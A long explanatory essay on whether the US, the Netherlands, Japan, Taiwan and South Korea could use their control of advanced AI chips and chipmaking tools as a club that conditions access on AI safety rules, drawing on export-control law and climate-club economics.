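# Could the chipmaking states act as a club that enforces AI safety rules?

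## Advanced chips, export controls and the idea of a safety club

In economics, a club is a group of states that share a benefit and withhold it from, or penalise, states that do not meet the group's rules. One proposal for making AI safer is for the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea ("the five") to form such a club. Together they perform most of the steps needed to make the most advanced AI chips. They would sell those chips, and the machines that make them, to any state that accepted certain rules on how it develops and uses advanced AI, and to no others. The model is the climate club that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015, whose members would cut emissions and put a tariff on imports from countries outside it.

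No such club exists as of 4 December 2026. The five chipmaking states do restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines, mostly to China and mostly at American urging, but they adopted those restrictions for reasons other than AI safety. A safety club would aim to prevent very large harms, such as those from an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its makers can no longer control.

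### Why frontier AI needs so many chips

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Developers train these systems by feeding a very large body of text, images and code through a network of numerical weights, comparing the network's output with the right answer, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and most of the calculations can run at the same time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally a chip for drawing video-game images, does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few.

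Even so, one GPU is far too slow for a large training run. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs controls on commercial technology, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of calculations a chip can do each second times the number of bits in each calculation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. That is 16,000 TPP per chip, or about 10^15 calculations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a training run takes 10^26 calculations, a round figure for illustration, one H100 at full speed would need more than 3,000 years, 750 would need a little over four years, and 30,000 would need about 39 days. In practice it would take longer, because the chips spend part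 of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

That waiting is why the links between chips matter so much. After BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 in October 2022, the company released the A800 for Chinese customers, with a chip-to-chip link of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computing per answer than training did. But every question requires more computing, so a popular model keeps many chips busy for as long as people use it.

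### One chip from design to data centre

Nvidia's engineers design the B200, for example, one of the company's Blackwell chips, with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of what the chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors and checks the layout for faults. Nvidia has no factory that could make the chip, so it sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs.

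TSMC buys its machines and materials from specialists. It starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, and builds the circuits up in layers. For each layer, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical (photoresist), projects a pattern onto it, and etches the pattern. The projection step is called lithography, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and print the finest patterns in fewer steps. A factory with only DUV machines can still make quite fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. MacroPolo, a think tank on China's economy, estimates that each one costs more than $150 million and takes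 18 months to build.

The finished wafer carries logic dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the calculating. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that TSMC makes them about 16 weeks before the chip ships. A logic die can only work as fast as data reaches it, so the B200 also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. According to MacroPolo, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM for AI chips. Roughly eight weeks before shipment, TSMC mounts the logic dies and memory stacks together on one base, a step called advanced packaging.

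Epoch AI finds that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic dies. Memory and packaging were therefore the main limits on how many AI chips the world could make that year. The estimates are based on sales revenue and guessed prices rather than chip counts, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even if they were well off. Memory is thus a strong candidate for anyone who wants to restrict a country's AI chips by withholding a component.

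Finally, other firms build the packaged chips into servers, and a data centre operator wires thousands of them together. Nvidia is now moving some of the chain to the United States. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes chip production with TSMC in Arizona, packaging with Amkor and SPIL, and assembly in Texas with Foxconn and Wistron. The inputs still travel between countries, and the consulting firm Accenture estimated that a typical chip's inputs could cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches its buyer.

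A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that very few suppliers can perform and that buyers cannot soon replace. EUV lithography is the clearest case. A country that cannot buy chips feels the shortage within months, but it can try to make its own. Withholding chipmaking tools makes this much harder, although the effect takes years to show and the machines the country already owns keep working. A club would presumably want to control both chips and tools.

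### How export controls work

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or services abroad. In the United States, a chip exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can grant the licence, refuse it, or grant it with conditions. For sensitive cases, BIS announces in advance whether it is inclined to approve or refuse applications, and a "presumption of denial" comes close to a ban.

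*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four things that can trigger a licence requirement. The first is the item, such as a chip above a certain total processing performance (TPP). The second is the buyer, and the third is the use the buyer will make of an otherwise unrestricted good. The fourth is help from Americans, such as support for the production of advanced chips in China, which has required a licence for US citizens and companies since October 2022, even where no American product changes hands.

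BIS restricts sales to particular buyers mainly through the Entity List, a register of foreign companies, institutions and people whose activities it judges to be, or fears could become, contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a licence to sell them controlled goods and, in many cases, other goods too. The telecoms and chip company Huawei is the best-known Chinese entry. The criteria are broad enough that a future administration could plausibly use them to list a reckless AI developer. A weakness of the list is that it applies only to the parties it names. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, and because BIS did not list Honor under its new owners, Honor could resume dealing with American firms.

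The foreign direct product rule can extend American export controls to goods made abroad, including chips that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2011), which the bureau has amended heavily since, defines a direct product as the immediate product of using a technology or a piece of software. A foreign-made good can come under US law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, as when an engineer lays out a chip with American design software. It can also do so if it is made in a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself a direct product of American technology. This second condition is very broad because advanced chip factories everywhere use such equipment.

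For the rule to apply, a good that passes that test must also be of a certain kind and bound for a certain place or buyer. BIS then determines separately whether the sale needs a licence. The version of the rule for advanced computing chips at first covered goods headed for China or Macau, but now applies worldwide. BIS used the rule against Huawei in 2020, so foreign foundries with American equipment needed Washington's permission to make Huawei's chips. In December 2024 it extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin chip, and counted chips made with American machines as American. CSIS concludes that effectively every chip in the world now qualifies.

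This power has limits because ASML's machines are Dutch and much of the world's HBM is Korean. If the Dutch or Korean government does not cooperate, Washington has to threaten its allies' companies.

### What the existing controls are for

American officials have been fairly open about their aims. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said of China in December 2023: "No way are we going to let them catch up." The Congressional Research Service gives the stated purposes as keeping the American lead in chips and AI, slowing China's development of rival capabilities, and hindering Chinese policies that turn commercial technology to military use. Since 19 November 2026, the newest rule has required exporters to get a licence for AI chips going to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries remote use of more than 12 million TPP. In its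 announcement, BIS (2026) gives national security as the reason and mentions no condition on how anyone develops AI. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) places the rule in a wider effort, under way since 2022, to limit the computing that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, both civilian and military.

Current export controls are mostly a policy of denial, which withholds chips or tools from a state whatever it does, in order to limit its capability. A safety club would need conditional access, with members supplying chips to states that comply with its rules and withholding them from states that do not. Under the present rules, China would not be entitled to any more chips even if it passed the world's strictest AI safety law.

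The US has put conditions on exports of chips and chip design software, but for purposes other than AI safety. In July 2025 BIS dropped licence requirements on design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. A month later it approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable AMD chip on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. A January 2026 rule, described in Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), requires companies that want to sell H200-class chips to China to certify that their customers have adequate security procedures and that American buyers will not face shortages. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips' performance, but the test does not cover how buyers use them.

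The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, came closest to a club in form. It divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen partner countries were exempt from licences, most others could buy chips within limits, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule assigned countries to tiers by their partnerships on security, intelligence and semiconductors, not by their records on AI safety. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

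### The free-rider problem

The reason to want an AI safety club, rather than leave each state to regulate its own developers, is that a cautious state bears the whole burden of its caution while every state shares the benefit. Suppose each of ten states can spend 4 units on making its AI safer, for example by testing models for longer or delaying a release. Each state's spending reduces a worldwide risk, and that reduction is worth 1 unit to each of the ten. If all ten spend, each gains 10 units for the 4 it spent. But a state gets back only 1 unit from its own spending, so it is 3 units better off not spending, whatever the others do. If every state reasons this way, none spends, and all ten are worse off than if they had all spent. This is the free-rider problem, which also affects climate policy.

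Cooperation is harder on AI safety than on climate in at least one respect. A country that cuts its emissions does not usually hand its neighbour a strategic advantage, but a country that slows its AI developers may see a rival overtake it militarily and commercially. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe raises this point in *Chips for Peace* (2024), his outline of a chip-based agreement among the United States and its allies. He writes that states may loosen their AI laws to attract capital and talent, or want state-controlled systems of their own, even though all of them would lose from a global catastrophe. AI may also differ from emissions in that the danger comes mainly from the least careful developer, in which case one careless state could cause a disaster that also harms nine careful ones.

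Some precautions are worth taking even without a club, since a state's own citizens are often the first people its AI systems would harm. For the rest, a club is meant to change the incentives. If a state that refuses to spend the 4 units also loses its supply of advanced chips, and the chips are worth more than 3 units to it, it is better off being careful.

### The argument in six premises

The argument for a chip club can interest people who think AI catastrophe is unlikely, as long as they think the risk is high enough to make some common rules worth having. Given that, the argument needs all of the following.

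1. The five control something outsiders need. It has to be something that outsiders cannot soon buy elsewhere or make for themselves.
2. The members can state a safety condition and check whether a state meets it. O'Keefe concedes that the content of safety standards is still an open question, and that nobody yet knows whether verification is possible at a cost states would accept.
3. Outsiders would rather comply than go without. The price of compliance might be inspections, or a slower AI programme, or plain loss of face.
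4. The five would act together and accept the rules themselves. This is two demands in one, and the second falls hardest on the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers.
5. The members can keep evasion small, whether it takes the form of smuggled chips, front companies or computing rented in a third country.
6. The control lasts long enough to matter. China has been trying since 2014 to build a chip industry that needs no foreign help.

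The argument needs all six premises to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all six would hold only about 26 per cent of the time. But the premises are not independent. Smuggling and home-made chips both reduce what outsiders lose by refusing, so problems with the fifth or sixth premise also weaken the third. Most of the premises are also matters of degree, and a club that leaked a little might still persuade a state that was already close to agreeing. The second premise leaves less room for partial success, because without a condition that someone can check, the five could not tell which outsiders had earned their chips and would be left with their existing policy of denial.

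## How a club with penalties can overcome free-riding

Most of the theory behind a chip club comes from economists who study environmental treaties. No court can hold a country to a promise it no longer finds worth keeping, a problem the chipmaking states would also face. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which treaties countries would keep out of self-interest alone. He concluded from two different models that such treaties do little when many countries share an environmental resource.

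### Why voluntary agreements stay small

This example again has ten states, but the precaution is more expensive and more valuable. Each state can pay 10 to give every state, itself included, a benefit of 3. If k states pay, each of them ends up with 3k − 10, and each of the others ends up with 3k.

| States that pay | Each payer gets | Each non-payer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
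| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | – |

If only three states contributed, each would lose 1, but if four did, each would gain 2. The minimum profitable coalition, meaning the smallest group whose members all gain even if nobody else joins, is therefore four states.

The group also stops growing at four. If a fifth state joins, each of the five gets 5. But any one of them can then leave and get 12, because the other four still come out ahead and will go on paying, so a group of five shrinks back to four. None of the four gains by leaving, because the other three would lose money by carrying on and would give up, and the leaver would get nothing instead of 2. No outsider wants to join the four either, since it gets 12 outside and would get 5 inside. Economists call a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining a stable coalition.

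The four achieve 80 of the 200 units that all ten could have gained. With a hundred states, the stable group would still have four members, and it would achieve only 4 per cent of the possible gain. *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) similarly found, using its own model, that profitable and stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research since then and puts the usual number of members at two or three, and at no more than four under the cost and benefit functions that many models use.

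Barrett (1999) compared problems such as tuna fishing, the ozone layer and climate change, at least in their simplest forms, to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the others do. In *International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) think chicken is the better comparison. In chicken, each player wants the other to give way, but both suffer if neither does. Once three states have signed, the fourth gains by signing, because the three would not act without it. Every state would still rather be one of the six that benefit without signing.

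Grabisch and colleagues also describe a more hopeful school of thought, which assumes that any exit ends the whole agreement. All ten states would then stay in, since a state that left would get nothing instead of 20. But the nine left behind could still gain 17 each by continuing, so their threat to end the agreement is hard to believe.

### Adding a penalty

A better threat would hurt the departing state in another area, where carrying it out does not wreck the agreement. When all ten states contribute, each gets 20. A state that leaves saves its contribution of 10 and loses only the 3 that this contribution brought it, so it gets 27. If the other nine can impose a penalty above 7, each state does better by staying, and all ten stay. Nobody then has to impose the penalty or bear the losses it would cause.

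Economists usually look for this penalty in trade. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, lists several studies that do so, including Barrett (1997). He considers trade more promising than the alternatives others have tried, such as side payments and shared research.

The penalty often depends on how many states impose it. Suppose a state gains 7 units by staying outside the club, before any penalty, and each member can reduce that gain by 1 unit. A club of four cannot persuade a fifth state to join. Only with eight members does the penalty exceed the gain, so that the club begins to grow by itself. Treaties can avoid this problem with a ratification threshold, a clause under which nothing takes effect until enough states have signed. No state then has to follow the rules, or punish outsiders, while the club is too small to succeed.

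### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) estimated how large a penalty would be needed to overcome free-riding on climate change. Members of the proposed club promise to make their emitters pay at least a set price per tonne of carbon dioxide, through a tax, tradable permits or both. They also charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus rejected the more familiar duty on the carbon content of each import, because most emissions do not come from making traded goods. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a carbon duty would give it almost no reason to clean up its coal-fired power stations.

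His model divides the world into 15 regions, among them the United States, China, the European Union and tropical Africa, with output, emissions and trade at roughly their 2011 levels. Each region adds up what it would spend on cutting emissions, the climate damage it would avoid, and what the tariffs would cost or earn it, and joins if it is better off inside the club. To find stable groups, a computer program starts with some set of members and picks regions at random to join or leave. It keeps the change if every region that switches gains. It stops when no switch succeeds or when the groups begin to repeat. This is a stricter test than the one for the ten states above, because several members can leave together.

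Nordhaus ran 44 versions of his model, combining carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent brought in essentially every region, and at $50 a tariff of 5 per cent secured more than 90 per cent of the possible gains. He also ran simulations that started with the countries that took on binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which had no penalty for staying out. That group fell apart in every simulation.

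His figures for the United States show how the tariff works. He assumes a carbon price of $25 and a club that already includes all the other high-income countries. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and benefiting from other countries' emissions cuts, and loses $1.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff, it loses $8.6 billion a year by staying out and gains $35.5 billion a year by joining. Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion it gains as a member by charging tariffs on the countries still outside.

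The club nearly fails when it requires a carbon price of $100 a tonne. Even a 10 per cent tariff does not bring everyone in, and at medium tariffs the world's average carbon price is lower than when the club requires only $50. Nordhaus explains this by the gap between the carbon price a country would choose by itself and the price the club requires. A country as large as China or the United States might choose a price of about a tenth of the worldwide damage from a tonne. It would have to go from $2.50 to $25 to join a $25 club, and from $10 to $100 to join a $100 club. Cutting emissions costs more and more as the price rises, but the tariff stays the same, so most countries would rather pay the tariff. With few members left to charge it, staying out becomes even cheaper.

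The same tariff also works better on some regions than others. Across the 40 versions with a tariff, Canada joined 88 per cent of the time and South Africa 45 per cent. South Africa's economy emits a lot of carbon for its size, so the club would require more of it. The countries whose behaviour the club most wants to change may be the hardest to recruit.

### Retaliation and the cost of punishing

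All these results assume that outsiders accept the tariffs without retaliating. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. He described his model as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal, and he warned that tying climate policy to trade could damage a trading system that has raised living standards around the world.

Iverson thinks the assumption is least safe for a small club, which has little trading power and may provoke retaliatory tariffs. A small club also has to make expensive emission cuts at home while cheap cuts elsewhere are not made, and some of its polluting industry moves abroad. He cites the economists Böhringer and Rutherford, who simulated tariff threats by the European Union and China against the United States and concluded that the United States may be "too big to punish".

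His remedy is to ask less of outsiders than of members. Members set their own carbon price, and outsiders must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. The members choose the largest fraction that outsiders will accept without starting a trade war. With the United States and the European Union as the only members, Iverson estimates that an ordinary climate club would achieve 9 per cent of the ideal worldwide cut in emissions, against 7 per cent with no cooperation. His two-tier version would achieve 32 per cent, with outsiders charging 43 per cent of the members' price. He had to assume the point at which outsiders retaliate, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but it is plausible that the two-tier club would do better. In a more detailed trade model by Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, which he also discusses, a committed core of the United States, the European Union and China achieves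 68 per cent, but China would be the most important outsider in a chip club.

Carraro and Siniscalco point out that a country may gain from an environmental agreement and still lose from carrying out the sanctions that support it, which makes its threat to impose them less believable. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack both credibility and legitimacy. Nordhaus largely avoids the problem of sanctions hurting the country that imposes them, because a small tariff benefits the country that charges it. He contrasts this with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which would probably raise energy prices in Europe.

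Refusing to sell chips is an embargo, which has no such advantage. Eichner and Pethig (2015) simulated a climate agreement whose members threaten to stop trading with countries that refuse to join. Depending on how much the countries differed and on other assumptions, the threat was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases an embargo would have held an otherwise unstable worldwide agreement together, but the threat was not credible. Payments among the members could sometimes make it credible.

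A country's incentive to join depends a lot on who bears the cost of the penalties. Without the $36.7 billion from charging tariffs, the United States would still be $7.4 billion a year better off as a member than as a target of the tariff. If punishing outsiders cost it more than $7.4 billion a year, it would stay out. Members of a chip club would collect no tariffs, and their companies would lose sales.

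### When an outsider complies

In the ten-state example, a state stays in if the penalty is above 7, which is the cost of the precaution, 10, less the benefit that the state gets from its own precaution, 3. Call the cost d and the benefit b, and the penalty must be at least d − b. In a chip club the penalty is the loss of access to chips and chipmaking tools. If access is worth v to the outsider, it will expect to lose less than v for two reasons. It can replace some share s of the value, for example by smuggling chips, renting computing abroad or making chips at home. It may also doubt that the members will carry out the threat. If q is the chance that they do, the expected loss is q(1 − s)v, and the outsider complies if

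q(1 − s)v ≥ d − b.

Suppose access is worth 100 to an outsider, complying costs it 40 and brings it 5 in greater safety, and the members are 80 per cent likely to cut off access if it refuses. If the outsider can replace a share s of the lost access, it complies when its expected loss from refusing, 80(1 − s), is at least the net cost of complying, 35. It therefore complies if it can replace half of the lost access, but not if it can replace 60 per cent, because s can be at most about 0.56.

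If the outsider puts the chance at 50 per cent instead of 80, it complies only while s is at most 0.30. If the chance stays at 80 per cent but the club asks for twice as much, so that d is 80, s can be at most about 0.06. If d is above 85, the outsider refuses even if it can replace nothing. Nordhaus's club had the same problem at $100 a tonne. The condition also supports Iverson's remedy, in which a club that cannot strengthen its threat lowers d by asking for less.

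An outsider that can retaliate, as China could in 2025 by restricting exports of its rare earth magnets, lowers q by making the members less likely to carry out the threat.

An outsider could also accept the condition, take the chips and break the rules in secret. Climate economists have long treated this as a separate problem. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* cites Hovi and colleagues, who list three things a treaty must give countries reasons to do, which are to join with serious commitments, stay in, and keep the commitments. If the members would catch a cheat only half the time, the chance of losing the chips falls from 0.8 to 0.4. In the example, any outsider that could replace more than an eighth of the value would then rather cheat than comply.

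### Denial and conditional access

The condition leaves out the chance, r, that the members withhold chips even from a state that complies. With r included, complying lowers the chance of losing access only from q to r, and the condition becomes (q − r)(1 − s)v ≥ d − b. If r is 0.3 and the other numbers stay the same, s can be at most 0.30 instead of 0.56. Under a policy of denial, r equals q, so the left side is zero and the outsider takes only the precautions it would have taken anyway. Conditional access therefore works only if the outsider believes that it will get chips if it complies and risks losing them if it doesn't.

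A club could also start by offering rewards. In *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, a modelling study, rewards do the most to raise cooperation while few players cooperate, and the best policy switches to punishment once cooperation reaches a certain level. The study also notes that punishment is very difficult to carry out in international agreements. Whether a club can use chips to reward or punish a state depends on what that state can buy now. Refusing to sell chips would punish a state that now buys them freely, while an offer of the most advanced American chips would reward China, which cannot currently buy them.

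### How chips differ from tariffs

An outsider without chips can train fewer and smaller AI systems, whereas an outsider that accepts a tariff goes on emitting much as before. Members of a chip club therefore benefit from carrying out their threat even when it persuades nobody, which makes the threat more credible and raises q. This benefit also raises r, because members that want a rival's AI to stay weak have a reason to refuse it chips even if it complies, or to keep adding conditions. The benefit helps a safety club only if it raises q more than r.

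Carraro and Siniscalco describe a related problem in agreements that link environmental cooperation to shared research. Members gain an edge over other countries, but it shrinks as membership grows, so they may prefer to exclude some countries that want to join. In an ordinary climate club, everyone benefits when a new member cuts its emissions. When a chip club admits a new buyer, it gains a more careful AI developer but also a stronger competitor.

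On the other hand, a chip club would not need many members to begin with. A few countries charging tariffs have little leverage, which is why the imaginary club above needed eight members before it could grow. If a handful of states control a chokepoint, they can impose nearly the whole penalty from the start. They also depend more on each other, because one chipmaking state that keeps selling may supply much of what the others withhold, while a tariff club that loses a member loses only that member's share of the tariff.

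The penalty may also weaken with time. An outsider could escape a chip embargo by replacing one product, whereas escaping a tariff on all its exports would mean finding new buyers for everything at once. Replacing the chips is very hard, but its engineers can focus on that one problem, and the embargo gives them a reason to try. Chips the outsider had already received would also keep working. If s started at 0.1 and rose by 0.06 a year, the outsider in the example would stop complying in the eighth year. If AI became more valuable in the meantime, v would rise and strengthen the penalty. With v at 200, the outsider would comply until s reached about 0.78.

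Another advantage of the climate club is that its rule is a single number. Nordhaus preferred a carbon price to national emission targets partly because countries can negotiate over one figure, whereas separate targets invite each group of countries to bargain for a better share at the expense of the rest. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem (2026)* proposes a less simple club that accepts any form of regulation, partly because a World Trade Organization ruling on shrimp imports required the United States to admit goods from countries whose different rules achieved the same environmental aim. AI safety has no obvious equivalent of a carbon price, so a chip club would have to compare different rules from the start.

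Emission cuts add up, so a tonne cut in Canada helps as much as a tonne cut in India. Precautions in AI may not add up this way if the danger comes mainly from the least careful developer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an AI race between the United States and China could become a race to the bottom on safety and end with humanity losing control of its AI systems.

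In a variant of the ten-state example, nobody benefits unless all ten states pay 10, in which case each gets 30. If the other nine pay, the tenth would lose 30 by saving 10, so it pays without any penalty. This removes the free-riding problem, but each state now has to trust all the others. One state that doubts the danger or expects to win the race is enough to ruin the agreement, even if the club has persuaded the other nine.

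AI risk probably lies between the two cases, at a point that depends on how dangerous each careless state is. Suppose that careful states never cause a catastrophe and that each careless one has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so. The chance of catastrophe is then 40 per cent with ten careless states, 23 per cent with five and 5 per cent with one. Precautions add up almost as emission cuts do, so a club that only half of the ten states join is still well worth having. If each careless state instead has a 50 per cent chance, the risk with five of them is still 97 per cent, and the same club is nearly useless. Nordhaus left this kind of danger out of his model. He thought that if emissions past some threshold brought unlimited damage, an agreement might survive one country leaving but not several joining and leaving.

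When the danger comes mainly from a few reckless developers, the direct effect of withholding chips matters most. A state without enough computing power to build a dangerous system cannot undermine other states' precautions, whether or not it accepts the club's rules. This is also the best safety argument for simply denying chips, with no safety condition to set or verify.

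## Which of the five controls what in chipmaking

The argument for a club first assumes that the five control something outsiders cannot soon buy elsewhere or make themselves. People usually defend this premise with market shares, and large ones are easy to find. *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region holds over 65 per cent of the world market.

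A high market share is weak evidence of control by itself. Japan makes 88 per cent of wafer handlers, the machines that move silicon discs around a factory, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which uses data from around 2021. But wafer handlers are fairly simple, and the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China make them too, so a Japanese embargo would probably cause an outsider only temporary trouble.

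### Three tests for a chokepoint

A chokepoint has few suppliers, no near substitute and a long replacement time.

How much of the supply the members must control depends on how much the outsider buys. Suppose the members make 90 of the 100 machines sold each year, and nobody else can expand quickly. If the members refuse to sell to it, an outsider that needs 5 machines can still get them all, but one that needs 40 can get 10 at most. China is in the position of the larger buyer. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours tighter controls, used figures from the five largest toolmakers in its report *Selling the Forges of the Future*. These companies are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. They make an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of all chipmaking equipment, and in 2024 they earned $38 billion in China,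 39 per cent of their revenue.

A substitute can weaken a country's control over a chipmaking technology. The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China, but the Chinese foundry SMIC makes 7-nanometre-generation chips by using DUV machines with repeated exposures. TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025) summarises a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which finds that China could use this wasteful method on a large enough scale to narrow the gap in computing power.

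Replacing a step in chipmaking means producing something of comparable quality in large quantities. The MATCH Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026 according to AIP, uses a similar test. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) defines a machine or component as a "key chokepoint" if no country of concern, such as China or Russia, makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. This definition doesn't take into account how many friendly countries make the machine. If a dozen do, they can cut off the supply only if all twelve refuse to sell.

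### What each state controls

**The United States** designs most AI chips. Nvidia alone accounts for the vast majority, according to the notes to a draft AI treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It. But design is a weak chokepoint, since China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries also design logic chips. American firms had 96 per cent of the market for chip design software around 2021, according to Lin, though Elcano lists Germany's Siemens as a main supplier. Lin points out that software is easier to transfer than machines, so it may be harder to control for long.

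American toolmakers have a firmer hold on their markets. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculates that in 2024 they had 61 per cent of the market for deposition tools, which coat the wafer with thin films. They also had 59 per cent of the market for dry etching tools, which carve fine patterns into those films, and 60 per cent for machines that polish the wafer flat. Chinese firms had 7 per cent of deposition and 11 per cent of dry etching, up from about 2 per cent of each in 2019. In atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time for the most advanced chips, Chinese firms had less than 1 per cent.

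These shares measure revenue, and CSET warns that they lag behind what companies can do. They also understate how much China can supply for itself. Assuming Chinese firms sold nearly all their dry etching tools at home and foreign makers sold 39 per cent of theirs to China, Chinese tools already met about a quarter of Chinese demand.

**The Netherlands** has the strongest single position. ASML, a Dutch company, has a monopoly on EUV machines. Around 2021 it also had about 91 per cent of the market for immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML as the world's largest toolmaker, with 2025 revenue of $27.5 billion.

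The best available forecast of how soon China could make its own advanced lithography machines comes from analysts at the bank UBS. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that they expect China to make immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years, but no viable EUV machine within ten. They judged China's progress partly from patents on light sources and lasers, which is indirect evidence. China has also missed its own targets. A 2015 government roadmap called for domestic immersion machines by 2025, but the House Select Committee found that China had not yet produced a commercially viable one. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that the same roadmap called for Chinese firms to supply half the country's 90-nanometre lithography machines, a much older type, before 2020.

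If UBS is right, EUV is the more durable monopoly, but immersion DUV may matter more for the next few years because China uses it in place of EUV.

**Japan** controls the tools that coat wafers with photoresist for advanced lithography. Tokyo Electron and Screen made 96 per cent of them, while China, Germany and South Korea make only simpler versions. Nikon made 9 per cent of immersion DUV machines and ASML made the rest. Japanese firms had 29 per cent of the dry etching market in 2024.

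Elcano notes that Japan also leads in very pure materials but doesn't give its share. Photoresists are probably the better chokepoint, because a factory uses them up and has to keep buying. Silicon wafers are a weaker one because firms in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea also sell them.

**Taiwan** makes the processors. TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives. TSMC also leads in the advanced packaging that AI chips need. Ordinary packaging is easier to find elsewhere, and four of the ten largest packaging contractors in 2024 were Chinese.

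**South Korea** is home to two of the three HBM suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung. The third, Micron, is American. One analysis cited by the House Select Committee estimated that Huawei would make 800,000 of its best AI chips in 2025 by drawing on stockpiled HBM, but only about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remained scarce. The US government's estimate for 2025 was no more than 200,000, so the totals are very uncertain, but the predicted fall suggests that Huawei's output could depend heavily on its memory supply.

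The table gives the time China would need to replace each step. The two lithography forecasts come from UBS, and the rest are rough judgements based on whether Chinese firms already sell something similar and how complex the product is.

| State | Main firms | Step | Share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, AMD | AI chip design | Vast majority (If Anyone Builds It) | Under 2 years for usable designs |
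| United States | Synopsys, Cadence | Design software | 96%, c. 2021 (Lin) | 2–5 years |
| United States | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Deposition | 61%, 2024 (CSET) | 2–5 years; longer for atomic layers |
| United States | Lam Research, Applied Materials | Dry etching | 59%, 2024 (CSET) | 2–5 years |
| Netherlands | ASML | EUV lithography | 100% (TechInsights) | Over 10 years (TNW) |
| Netherlands | ASML | Immersion DUV lithography | About 91%, c. 2021 (Lin) | 2–5 years (TNW) |
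| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Photoresist coating tools | 96%, c. 2021 (Lin) | 2–5 years |
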